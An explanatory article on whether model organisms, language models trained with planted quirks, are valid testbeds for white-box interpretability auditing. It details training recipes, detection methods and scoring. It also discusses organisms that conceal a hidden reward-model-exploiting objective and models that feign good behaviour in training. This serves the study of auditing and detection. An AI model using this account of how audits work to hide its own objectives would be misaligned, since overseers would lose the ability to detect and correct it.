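# Are Model Organisms Valid Tests of White-Box Interpretability? How Training Method Changes What the Methods Find

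## What a model organism is and how one is trained

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers deliberately train to show a known, usually undesired, behaviour so that they can study it. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for animals that are harder to work with. Hubinger, Schiefer, Denison and colleagues (2023) argued for building such models in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. At the time, they believed the field had almost no strong empirical evidence about the failures researchers feared most, such as an AI system that tricks its own training process or its operators.

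Researchers now also use model organisms to test auditing tools. An auditor is a person or program that examines a model for behaviour its developers may not know about. Because researchers planted the behaviour in the model organism themselves, they can check whether the auditor identifies it correctly. With a black-box method, the auditor sends the model prompts and reads its responses. A white-box method also uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a response) or its weights (the parameters set during training).

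Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small models to bring up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. Suppose an auditor who doesn't know this applies a white-box method to one of these models and correctly reports a fixation on submarines. The method has passed a test, but anyone who wants to rely on it needs to know whether the auditor could also use it to find a bias that nobody planted, in a model that went through only ordinary training. The submarine result is evidence about that only if the planted fixation resembles the unplanted bias in the ways that affect whether the method can detect it.

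This kind of planted behaviour is called a quirk. It has a trigger, which is the context that elicits it (here, a military topic), and a reaction, which is what the model then does (here, mention submarines). The quirk expression rate is the share of responses to trigger prompts that show the reaction. For one version of the submarine organism, Szablewski and colleagues measured a rate of 80.5% over 435 military prompts, compared with 20.7% for the same model without the quirk. Both had a rate of 0.0% on 1,000 general prompts. The training therefore exaggerated a habit the model already had, almost entirely within the trigger context.

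### When an organism is a valid proxy

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Model Organism* that anyone who scores interpretability methods on model organisms implicitly assumes that the organisms represent deployed models well enough for the findings to carry over. "Well enough" can mean two different things, and evidence against one may not refute the other.

In the strong sense, organisms are a valid proxy if scores on them predict the level of success on behaviours that arose in ordinary training. In the weak sense they need only preserve the ranking of methods. Suppose that method A names the quirk in 80% of organisms and method B in 50%. If A then names 30% of unplanted behaviours and B names 10%, the organisms gave the wrong levels but the right ranking. If A names 10% and B names 30%, they were no use for either purpose. (These figures are invented.)

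A developer deciding whether to release a model after an audit found nothing needs model organisms to be valid in the strong sense, since a clean result means little if the method misses most real problems. A researcher choosing which of two methods to improve needs only the weak sense. The two senses also fail for different reasons. If something in the training makes every quirk easier to find, by about the same amount for every method, it inflates the methods' success rates but doesn't change their ranking. The ranking changes only if the training leaves a trace that some methods detect and others do not.

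### Ordinary post-training: the example of OLMo 2

Knowing how models ordinarily acquire their behaviour helps in judging how closely a planted behaviour resembles an unplanted one. Few developers publish their training data, but the research institute Ai2 does so for its OLMo 2 family of models. Szablewski and colleagues therefore built most of their organisms on the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has about one billion parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini, Groeneveld and colleagues, 2025) describes its training.

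The model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in 4 trillion tokens of text, and then in a further 50 billion tokens that the OLMo team selected for quality. At this point it can continue a text but does not yet work well as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. For this stage, the team follows an open recipe that Lambert, Morrison, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) published in *Tülu 3* because open recipes lagged behind proprietary ones.

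In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good responses (866,138 prompts for the 1B model). The second stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The team collects responses to each prompt from a pool of 20 models of different families and sizes, and from OLMo 2 itself. GPT-4o rates them for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. The response with the highest average rating becomes the chosen one, and the team draws the rejected one from the rest. The preference data for the 1B model contain 378,301 such pairs. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a reward only when a program can confirm that its response is right, as with the answer to a maths problem.

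The 1B model's average score over ten benchmarks rose from 36.9 after SFT to 40.6 after DPO and 42.7 at the end of training. Its safety score fell from 93.2 to 89.9 to 87.6 over the same stages, which was presumably unintended.

The OLMo report also describes a small but clear case of a behaviour that nobody planted. The team noticed that synthetic instructions mentioning a date cutoff were associated with models that made up cutoff dates and opened their responses with "As an AI language model...". They filtered those instructions out of the later version of the SFT data, which they used for the 1B model. Developers encounter unplanted quirks in roughly this way, where a minor feature of a very large dataset produces a habit, and they have to notice the habit before they look for its source in the data.

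### Teaching a quirk by example: transcripts and documents

The most common ways of making an organism reuse supervised fine-tuning. The model sees a text and training raises the probability of each token given the tokens before it. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

L = −Σₜ log πθ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where πθ is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives to a token. What varies between recipes is the kind of text.

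Transcript distillation (TD) trains the model on chat transcripts that demonstrate the quirk. In an invented example for the submarine quirk, a user asks how armies keep soldiers fed on a long campaign. The response covers depots, lorries and field kitchens, then adds that submarines have carried supplies past blockades and deserve more attention than they get. The model learns the behaviour in the same form it will later show, as an assistant answering a user.

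Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on documents, such as news articles, advertisements or résumés, that another language model has written to describe or imply the behaviour. For the same quirk, an invented document might read: "The county's military museum reopened on Saturday with new rooms on cavalry, signals and field medicine. Visitors queued longest for the submarine gallery, and the curator remarked that no history of a war is complete without one." The document has no user or assistant turns, and the model trains on it as it would on pretraining text. The association then has to carry over to the model's own responses.

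Experiments show that it does carry over, with exceptions. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deeply models believe facts implanted by SDF, and found that SDF often, but not always, produces genuine belief. This is less of a concern with TD, because the data directly show the behaviour the researchers want. But SDF is closer to how a model learns most of what it knows about the world.

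### Teaching a quirk by contrast: preference pairs

DPO trains on pairs of responses. Rafailov, Sharma, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human preferences. For a single pair the loss is

L = −log σ( β [ log( πθ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( πθ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen response (w for "win") and y_l is the rejected one (l for "lose"). πθ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole response y. π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a fixed comparison model, normally a frozen copy of the model from the start of this stage of training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the logarithms are natural. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the comparison model.

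Each logarithm inside the brackets measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began. At the start, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training then raises the chosen response's log-ratio to +10 and lowers the rejected response's to −10, the difference is 20. Multiplying this by β = 0.05, the value Szablewski and colleagues used for their post-hoc DPO runs, gives 1. σ(1) is 0.731, so the loss falls to 0.313.

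A log-ratio of +10 makes the whole response about 22,000 times as likely as before, but over 200 tokens that averages an increase of about 5% per token. With β = 0.5, a difference of 2 would have been enough for the same loss, which is why a small β lets the model drift further from where it started.

Rafailov and colleagues also worked out how a pair changes the model's weights. Each step raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, scaled by a factor that depends on how badly the model still orders the two. In the example this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.27 during training, so a pair that the model already orders correctly changes the weights less.

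What the model learns from a pair therefore depends on how its two responses differ. For example, two cake recipes might be identical except that the chosen one sets the oven to 450°F and the rejected one sets it to 350°F. (The correct temperature is 350°F. The false one is among the facts that Szablewski and colleagues planted in another of their organisms.) The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Before the temperature, both recipes have the same tokens in the same context, so those terms and their effects on the weights cancel when the loss subtracts one response's log-probability from the other's. Nearly all of the training signal comes from the temperature itself, though a small difference can remain in the words after it, because they follow different numbers.

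Suppose the temperature is a single token, and the model initially gives "450" a probability of 0.02 and "350" a probability of 0.90. Training changes these to 0.60 and 0.30. The log-ratios are then log 30 = 3.40 and log(1/3) = −1.10, which differ by 4.50, and with β = 0.05 the loss is 0.587 (ignoring the tokens that follow). The false temperature is now twice as likely as the true one, but the loss has fallen only about a quarter of the way from 0.693 to 0.313. Since almost nothing else in the pair can lower the loss, training keeps raising the probability of "450" relative to "350".

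When TD trains a model on the same chosen recipe, every token of the response enters the loss with full weight, including the greeting, layout and phrasing of whichever program wrote it. The model therefore learns much of that program's style along with the false temperature. This comparison is fair for the organisms of Szablewski and colleagues, who made their TD data by dropping the rejected responses from the post-hoc DPO pairs. It is also consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that, in their own organisms, DPO kept the model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning did.

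Such clean pairs are not typical of ordinary preference data, however. In the OLMo 2 mix, the two responses to a prompt often come from different models and may differ in length, tone and correctness at the same time. A pair that differs in one fact is therefore somewhat artificial, even if each response looks natural on its own.

### Post-hoc and integrated training

All of these recipes usually use post-hoc training, in which the researcher downloads a finished model and trains it briefly on data about the quirk. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Is Different*, call training on such concentrated data "narrow finetuning" and contrast it with the diverse mixtures on which AI companies train.

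In integrated training, the researcher returns to an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the model), adds the quirk to the data of an original training stage, and runs that stage again. Szablewski and colleagues do this with the DPO stage of OLMo 2. Their stated aim is to approximate what the original data would have looked like if it had happened to be consistent with the quirk. Their integrated runs start from the checkpoint after SFT, and their post-hoc runs start from the one after DPO. Neither checkpoint includes the reinforcement-learning stage, so even the post-hoc runs don't start from a fully finished model.

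There are several ways to add a quirk to existing preference data. The researchers first tried swapping the labels on pairs whose rejected response already showed the quirk, but they abandoned this because it limited them to quirks already in the data and corrupted pairs meant to teach helpfulness or safety. For a preference for Italian food, they had a language model rewrite chosen responses in the existing data. For false facts about cake, they added entirely new synthetic pairs. For a tendency to mention submarines, they searched outside preference datasets for military prompts, rewrote the chosen response to mention submarines, and used the original as the rejected response. In every case, the altered or added pairs made up less than 2.5% of the data.

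The amount of training varies widely. The table shows the figures Szablewski and colleagues report for the submarine quirk. The post-hoc figures are for versions trained on quirk data alone.

| Recipe | Starting checkpoint | Examples seen | Learning rate | Quirk expression rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | after SFT | 385,283 (1.81% with the quirk) | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 80.5% |
| Post-hoc DPO | after DPO | 368 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 74.9% |
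| Post-hoc TD | after DPO | 1,040 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 75.2% |
| Post-hoc SDF | after DPO | 384 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 74.9% |

The post-hoc DPO organism reached nearly the same expression rate as the integrated one after training on 368 pairs, all about submarines. The integrated run used about 7,000 quirk pairs mixed with some 378,000 others. At 16 pairs per update, the post-hoc run made 23 updates, at four times the integrated run's learning rate. The integrated run made about 3,010 updates of 128 pairs each, and on average two or three pairs in each update carried the quirk. The rest trained the model in everything else a good assistant does. If the way a quirk is trained in affects the activations, these two procedures should affect them differently, even though the resulting models behave much alike.

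Integrated training still only imitates how a model would acquire a quirk naturally, because researchers choose the quirk, write its data, and add the pairs at only one stage. Szablewski and colleagues expect that a quirk planted earlier, such as in pretraining, would be harder to detect because its signal would be more diffuse, but they did not test this. The method is also expensive and requires the original training data, which rules out most models people use. Researchers can also alter an organism after training, for example by averaging its weights with those of the original model, so the table does not list every recipe.

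Researchers disagree about what success on any of these models implies about behaviour that nobody planted. One view is that the testbeds are sound, because planted behaviour is similar enough to unplanted behaviour and developers' own post-training is probably much narrower than pretraining, as Cloud and Slocum grant. A second view is that the testbeds are too easy. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) infer this danger in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* from organisms whose activations on random text were enough to reveal the general content of the fine-tuning data. A third view is that scores depend on the training recipe and can be too high or too low, since Szablewski and colleagues found large differences between organisms that behave alike, and Wang and colleagues found that one white-box method revealed a quirk more easily in organisms that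 had kept more of the original model's abilities.

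## The white-box methods and how their success is scored

The dispute is about scores, so this section explains what each method computes and what its score measures. Six white-box methods recur in this literature. All of them start from a model's activations, and most can also use a second model for comparison.

### Activation differences

OLMo 2 1B has 16 layers. The model holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in a text, and each layer in turn computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the current position into a probability for every possible next token. From here on, an activation h is the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token position.

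Much of what an activation encodes concerns the text itself, such as its topic, language and grammar. An auditor who wants to know what training changed needs to remove all that. With a reference model, which is a version of the model without the quirk, they can run both models on the same text and subtract:

δ = h_organism − h_reference

This is the activation difference, and model diffing means studying a model through such differences. As a toy example, suppose the organism's activation is (2.1, −0.4, 1.3) and the reference model's is (2.0, −0.9, 1.3). Then δ is (0.1, 0.5, 0.0), so training mainly changed the second number.

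A single δ still depends on the text, so researchers average it over many texts. The average, δ̄, retains what training added to every activation, while changes that occur only with particular texts tend to average out. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues averaged over 10,000 samples of pretraining text, separately for each of the first five token positions, at the middle layer. Szablewski and colleagues used the last 3 positions of the prompt and the first 32 of the response from 10,000 chat exchanges, at layers 7, 14 and 15 (counting from 0, so layer 15 is the last). They did not filter these exchanges for the triggers, so a few conversations about war may have contributed to the submarine organism's average.

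In the main results, the reference model for OLMo is the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning. So for a post-hoc organism, the difference δ̄ includes the effects of OLMo's ordinary DPO stage as well as those of the brief training on submarines that instills the quirk.

### Turning a vector into tokens

At the end of its normal computation, a model rescales the final activation to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies these two steps directly to a vector from an earlier point and skips the layers in between:

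p = softmax( W_U · norm(δ̄) )

The product gives each token a number called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a vocabulary of only three tokens, with logits of 4 for "submarine", 2 for "ship" and 1 for "the", the exponentials would be 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. These add up to 64.7, so the probabilities would be 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The auditor reads the highest-ranked tokens at each position.

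Because of the rescaling step, the list of tokens depends on the direction in which training moved the activations and hardly at all on how far it moved them. Some tokens will rank highest even when the difference in activations is pure noise, so a list alone is not evidence that training added anything.

Patchscope gets tokens from the same vector but uses more of the model's computation. The auditor writes a prompt that repeats one word on either side of an arrow, does the same with a second word, and ends with a question mark. At the last token, they insert the scaled difference λδ̄ into the model's activations and record the model's prediction for the next token. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to produce a word that matches what the inserted vector encodes. Minder and colleagues used a language model to search for the best λ and combined results over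 several prompts. For an organism trained on false facts about cake, the top token was "Culinary", with a probability of 0.516.

The logit lens assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at every layer, which is doubtful for early layers. Layer 7 might encode submarines along one direction, which later layers then convert into the direction that W_U links to the word. The logit lens would miss the concept at layer 7, or return unrelated tokens. A recent modification, the Jacobian lens, corrects for such changes between layers before it converts the vector into tokens. (A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which gives the amount by which each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly.)

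Szablewski and colleagues fitted one Jacobian lens for each reference model, using text from Wikipedia, and combined it with the organism's own unembedding matrix. The two lenses give identical results at the last layer because nothing remains to correct there. The researchers report each lens's best score over three layers, including the last. When the last layer scores highest for both lenses, the Jacobian lens adds no independent evidence.

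### Steering the model with the difference

Activation steering uses δ̄ to change what the organism writes. While the organism generates a response, the auditor adds a scaled copy of the average difference to its activations at every token position:

h′ = h_organism + αδ̄

The organism's activation is the reference model's activation plus δ. To the extent that δ is close to its average, δ̄, the steered activation is roughly h_reference + (1 + α)δ̄, so steering exaggerates whatever training changed. When α is too large, the text becomes incoherent, so Minder and colleagues used a language model to grade coherence and searched for the highest α at which the text still made sense.

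The auditor then reads the organism's responses to 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk, including requests for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and a bedtime story about a shy robot. If the steered jokes and stories repeatedly involve naval warfare and the unsteered ones do not, the auditor has a good idea of what the training was about.

The choice of α complicates comparisons between organisms, because the coherence grader often yields different values for organisms with the same quirk. In an informal check, Szablewski and colleagues steered every organism in a family with the family's lowest α, and the high scores tended to fall. Using the highest α did not raise the low scores, which suggests that the low-scoring organisms were not simply understeered. The researchers still list steering strength as a possible explanation for some of the differences they found.

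### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that breaks an activation into parts that people can label. Its encoder computes a value for each of many features:

f = JumpReLU( W_enc h + b_enc )

The SAE learns the matrix W_enc and the vector b_enc. JumpReLU keeps values above a threshold and sets the rest to zero, so only a small share of the features are active for any one activation. A decoder then approximates h from the active features. Training rewards the SAE for rebuilding h accurately with few active features, and as a result many features each respond to one recognisable thing, such as recipes or ships. Each feature gets a short text label describing what it responds to.

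Ready-made SAEs exist for only a few models, so Szablewski and colleagues used this method only on organisms they had built from Google's Gemma 3 1B. They used a public SAE with 16,384 features at layer 22 of 26. They ran the organism and the reference model on the same 50 general prompts and encoded both models' activations with the SAE. For each feature, they took the highest value over all token positions in each prompt and averaged these values over the prompts. They ranked the features by how much more active they were in the organism than in the reference model and kept the top 150, whose labels an auditor would read.

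Someone else trained this SAE before the organisms existed. If training on the quirk created a direction that the original model did not use, the SAE has no dedicated feature for that direction and can only represent it through existing features. The labels are another weak point, because a relevant feature can have a poor label. In these experiments, the method gave little usable signal on general prompts.

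### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will interpret. Its prompt consists of a layer number, a placeholder question mark for each activation, and a question such as whether the original text was positive in tone.

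After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. If h has length 50 and v has length 2, the formula multiplies v by 25 before adding it. This rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors from different sources, including activation differences, without a separate adjustment for each. It also removes the size of a difference, as the logit lens does. The researchers add v to h rather than replacing h because replacement made the activations grow too much during training.

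The oracle is trained on about one million examples of three kinds. In the first, it uses activations recorded during a conversation to answer questions about the hidden instructions given to another model, such as "talk like a pirate". The second kind consists of yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification tasks. In the third, the oracle receives the activations for up to 20 consecutive tokens and must predict the tokens before or after them. This third kind needs no human labels, so more examples can be made from any text.

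None of the activations used to train the oracle come from a fine-tuned model. When the oracle identifies a planted behaviour, it is generalising well beyond its training, and the auditor has no guarantee that it will do so for the next organism. If the input is an activation difference, the response should describe what fine-tuning changed and leave out the content of the text.

The results depend heavily on how much the auditor already knows. To recover a secret word that a model had learned to hide, Karvonen and colleagues used prompts designed to elicit it, then asked the oracle for it directly. An auditor can do this only if they already suspect that there is a secret word. Szablewski and colleagues assumed no such knowledge. They collected activation differences on 20 prompts unrelated to any quirk and gave the oracle ten versions of a generic instruction to describe the information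 in the activations.

### Blinded scoring

All of these methods produce readable output, and scoring them means deciding whether that output reveals the quirk. In a blinded set-up, an investigator, a language model that has not been told the quirk, reads the output and guesses what the quirk is. A judge that has been told the quirk then grades the guess.

Szablewski and colleagues measure steering's success with a hypothesis relevance score, which runs from 1 to 5. In each of 16 rounds, the organism writes six steered and six unsteered responses to each of 20 prompts, or 240 texts per round. Five investigators each read all the texts in a round and make a guess, and three judges grade each guess. The score is the average of the 240 grades from all 16 rounds.

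A score of 1 means complete failure, so an average of 1.4 is only slightly better than that. It could mean that one guess in ten earns a 5 and the rest earn a 1 (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4), or that four in ten earn a 2 and the rest earn a 1. Both patterns have the same average, but the first is much more useful to an auditor who can repeat the process and tell which guess to believe.

An investigator might also guess the quirk from the organism's unsteered texts alone, so as a control the researchers gave investigators only those texts. The score stayed close to 1 for most organisms. It was moderately high for the OLMo organisms that learned the submarine quirk from synthetic documents, so the researchers left these out of their main results. They also halved the number of texts in the steered condition at one layer, to check that investigators weren't doing better just because they had more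 to read. The results hardly changed.

To score an activation oracle, an investigator reads 250 of its descriptions, 50 from each of five prompts, and guesses the quirk. One judge passes the guess if its topic is roughly right, and a stricter judge applies criteria written for that quirk. The score is the average of the two verdicts, as a percentage, so 50% could mean that half the guesses passed both judges or that every guess passed only the first. There are 120 guesses per layer, and the paper reports the better of two layers. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the verdicts as independent when many rest on the same descriptions, and they don't account for the choice of the better layer.

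Minder and colleagues gave their investigator more freedom. It received the tokens from both Patchscope and the logit lens, along with steered and unsteered text, and in some runs it could also send a few prompts of its own to the organism and the reference model. For organisms trained on false facts, the investigator had to identify the core topic to earn a grade of 2 and specific facts to earn a higher one. This kind of blinded score depends on both the method and the investigator, so a better investigator could raise it even if the method stayed the same. The researchers repeated the analysis with a second investigator model and two more judge models, and found no clear effect of either choice. This is reassuring, but they tested only a few strong models.

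### Unblinded scoring

In an unblinded set-up, a judge that knows the quirk marks each item in the method's raw output as relevant or irrelevant. Szablewski and colleagues scored both lenses this way. At each position, the judge marked the 100 most probable tokens, and the researchers added up the probabilities of the relevant ones. They averaged these sums over all 35 positions to get the mean cumulative probability.

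Suppose that for the submarine organism, the judge finds three relevant tokens among the top 100 at one position: "submarine" with probability 0.12, "naval" with 0.05 and "torpedo" with 0.03. The other 97 tokens are irrelevant and add nothing, so the position scores 0.20. Suppose that ten positions score 0.20, five score 0.06, and the remaining twenty score 0. (These figures are invented.) The mean cumulative probability is then

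(10 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.06 + 20 × 0) / 35 = 2.3 / 35 = 0.066

The actual values for single organisms and layers range from 0 to 0.687. As with steering, the average can hide variation. An organism with a very clear signal at four positions and none elsewhere could score the same as one with a faint signal everywhere.

Minder and colleagues used a similar-sounding score, token relevance, which is the share of the top 20 tokens that the judge marks as relevant, whatever their probabilities. It takes the best position instead of the average. If the three tokens above were all in the top 20, that position would score 3/20, or 15%, and this would be the organism's final score even if the other 34 positions showed nothing. Their own experiments used only five positions. They also gave their judge a list of the most frequent tokens in the training data, which could make it more likely to accept a token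 that has no obvious link to the quirk.

For sparse autoencoders, the judge votes five times on whether each feature label is relevant, and the majority decides. The main score is the share of active features on the list that are relevant, so 9 relevant features out of 150 give 0.06. A second score weights each feature by the size of its change. If the changes total 400 across all 150 features and 12 across the 9 relevant ones, the weighted score is 0.03.

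### The noise floor

A method can score above zero without finding the quirk, because a judge looking for references to submarines may accept tokens like "deep" or "vessel", which can turn up in any model's output. The noise floor is an estimate of how high a score can get when there is no relevant quirk to find.

Szablewski and colleagues estimate the noise floor by applying the judge for one quirk to organisms that have a different one. Organisms trained on cake facts or Italian food learned nothing about submarines, so anything the submarine judge marks as relevant in their output is noise. For the two lenses, the researchers fit a t-distribution (a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, suited to small samples) to these control scores and use the upper end of its 95% interval as the floor.

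In an invented example, the submarine judge scores seven cake organisms and seven Italian food organisms, and the 14 scores have a mean of 0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.002. If the interval covers the central 95% of the curve, its upper end is 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, at about 0.008. The organism that scored 0.066 is far above this floor, but one that scored 0.006 would be within it, even if its list of tokens included "submarine".

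This estimate assumes that the control scores are independent draws from a single distribution, which the researchers use only as a working approximation. Organisms built from the same model with similar recipes may well produce the same stray tokens. The quirks also overlap. Cake and Italian food share words such as "oven" and "flour", so a judge for one may find relevant-looking tokens in an organism trained on the other. This would raise the floor and could hide a real but weak signal.

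For activation oracles at layer 7, the floor was 6.4% when the submarine judge assessed Italian food organisms and 3.6% when it assessed cake organisms. Almost all of this noise came from a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines. At layer 14, the floor was zero for every pair of quirks tested. For sparse autoencoders, each floor was fitted to only seven control scores, and the fit was so imprecise that some floors were above every control score while others were below several of them.

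### Why blinded and unblinded scores are not comparable

The scores use different units, as the table shows, but converting them to a common scale would not make them comparable.

| Method | Set-up | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens and Jacobian lens (Szablewski and colleagues) | unblinded | probability of relevant tokens, averaged over positions | 0 to 1 |
| Patchscope (Minder and colleagues) | unblinded | share of the top 20 tokens that are relevant, at the best position | 0% to 100% |
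| Sparse autoencoder (Szablewski and colleagues) | unblinded | share of top features with a relevant label | 0 to 1 |
| Steering (Szablewski and colleagues) | blinded | average grade of the investigators' guesses | 1 to 5 |
| Activation oracle (Szablewski and colleagues) | blinded | share of verdicts that accept the guess | 0% to 100% |

In unblinded scoring, a judge that already knows the quirk rates how much of a method's output relates to it. Blinded scoring tests whether someone who doesn't know the quirk can work it out from the output. Recognising a clue is much easier than drawing the right conclusion from it, so unblinded scores will often overstate a method's success, though they can also understate it.

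Suppose we apply the logit lens to two submarine organisms. In the first, the tokens "war" and "army" have a combined probability of 0.40 at every position. A judge could reasonably mark both as relevant because military topics are the trigger, so the organism would score 0.40. But an investigator seeing the same tokens would probably report an interest in the military and never mention submarines. In the second, "periscope", "sonar" and "torpedo" each have a probability of 0.001 at every position. This organism would score 0.003, below the floor in the earlier example, yet an investigator who noticed those three words together could well name the quirk.

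This limits what Szablewski and colleagues' scores can show. For a single method, they can show that one organism is easier to read than another, because the same procedure scored both. They can't show that steering works better than the logit lens, because an investigator had to guess the quirk only when steering was scored. To test whether organisms are valid in the weak sense, i.e. whether they rank methods correctly, an evaluator would have to give each method's output separately to the same investigator and have the same judge grade the guesses. Minder and colleagues gave their investigator the output of several methods at once, so its grades apply to those methods combined.

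## The case for testing on planted behaviours

When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they can count how often auditors miss it. Both blinded and unblinded scoring need a judge who knows what the model's quirk is, and nobody knows this for a model that has only been through ordinary training. An auditor who reports a bias in such a model can try to confirm it, but one who reports nothing can't tell whether the model is clean or they missed something.

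*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) measured how often Claude Opus 4.6's activations encoded a suspicion of being tested that its responses didn't mention. Nobody can observe that suspicion directly. The researchers could check that their measurement moved in the expected direction, for example that it tended to fall when they made test prompts more realistic, but not whether a reading of 20% was correct.

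Planting a behaviour also lets researchers make controlled comparisons. They can give one organism to several auditors with different tools, or plant the same quirk with two training methods and give both organisms to the same auditor. Unplanted quirks rarely allow this, because each appears in a particular model for reasons people may never learn.

### The original argument

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues worried about models that behave well in training so that they can pursue some other goal once deployed. Such a model would need several abilities at once, such as recognising when it is in training and reasoning about how to deceive. They thought this largely explained why nobody had seen one by 2023, so the lack of examples was weak evidence of safety. Researchers could meanwhile build and study each ability separately.

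Hubinger and colleagues also argued that a model skilled at deception would evade the available tests, so research on deception has to start with models known to be deceptive because someone made them that way. They expected interpretability to need at least several more years before it could be used to evaluate models for deception, and proposed model organisms as a testbed for developing it.

All this assumes that lessons from model organisms apply to other models. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that future models may fail in different ways, but expected to learn general facts about the causes of failure. That seems reasonable, but it is less obvious that lessons about detection will carry over, because a method may succeed by picking up a trace of how researchers planted the behaviour, and an unplanted behaviour might have no such trace.

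Their proposal included a scale of realism. At the bottom, researchers explicitly train or prompt a model to misbehave, which shows only that it can. At successively higher levels, the behaviour emerges in a set-up that makes it likely, in normal training, and in training designed to prevent it. They planned to begin with "maximal spoonfeeding" and reduce it step by step. The submarine organisms, like most organisms in tests of white-box methods, are at the bottom of this scale.

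### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

Marks and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a blind test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four human teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

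This was good evidence that a blind audit can succeed, but four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and people can't repeat the same audit once they know the answer. Researchers therefore later gave the task to automated agents, which can start afresh as many times as needed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of this organism built on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training corpus included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford University paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as including chocolate in recipes, and others are harmful, such as not recommending a visit to the doctor. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide its reason. To win, an auditor has to discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in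 reward models, rather than just list the habits.

In earlier experiments, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped automated agents win this game only when the SAE was trained on the same data as the organism. Agents failed with an SAE whose training data lacked the synthetic documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the successful SAE may have been, in effect, a complicated search tool for finding the incriminating documents. Such a tool would still help an auditor who has the training data, but the result doesn't show that an SAE can reveal a motive that didn't come from any particular document.

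They therefore tested a new method, the natural language autoencoder, without any of the organism's training data. One language model turns an activation h into a short text, and a second turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so the text has to carry much of the information in h. Both models start as copies of the organism, so their weights contain some knowledge of the invented paper, although none of the autoencoder's training text mentions it. A developer could do the same with a real model under audit.

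The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers chose because it had no knowledge of the original game. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to training data, agents won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, applied the autoencoder to the response, and read in the output that adding chocolate was a known bias of reward models.

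This improves on the earlier results because the evidence came from activations. Still, the agent failed in at least 85% of runs, and the result depended on the choice of layer. Autoencoders trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced text about reward models. Those trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model produced text that often mentioned individual biases but never what the biases had in common.

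The grading may also have helped the new method a little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier grader gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals, so they added a clause to the rubric to correct this. They then tuned the rubric until its grades agreed with those of two of the researchers on 22 reports. The change seems justified, and they applied the same rubric to every agent, but the new method was the most likely to produce evidence from internals.

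When agents could search the text from the first stage of training, they did well without the autoencoder. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the results cautiously.

### Secret words

A simpler organism makes it easier to see what a white-box method recovers. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each copy gives hints about its own secret word but never says the word or confirms a correct guess. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. It presumably has to represent the word internally to produce new hints.

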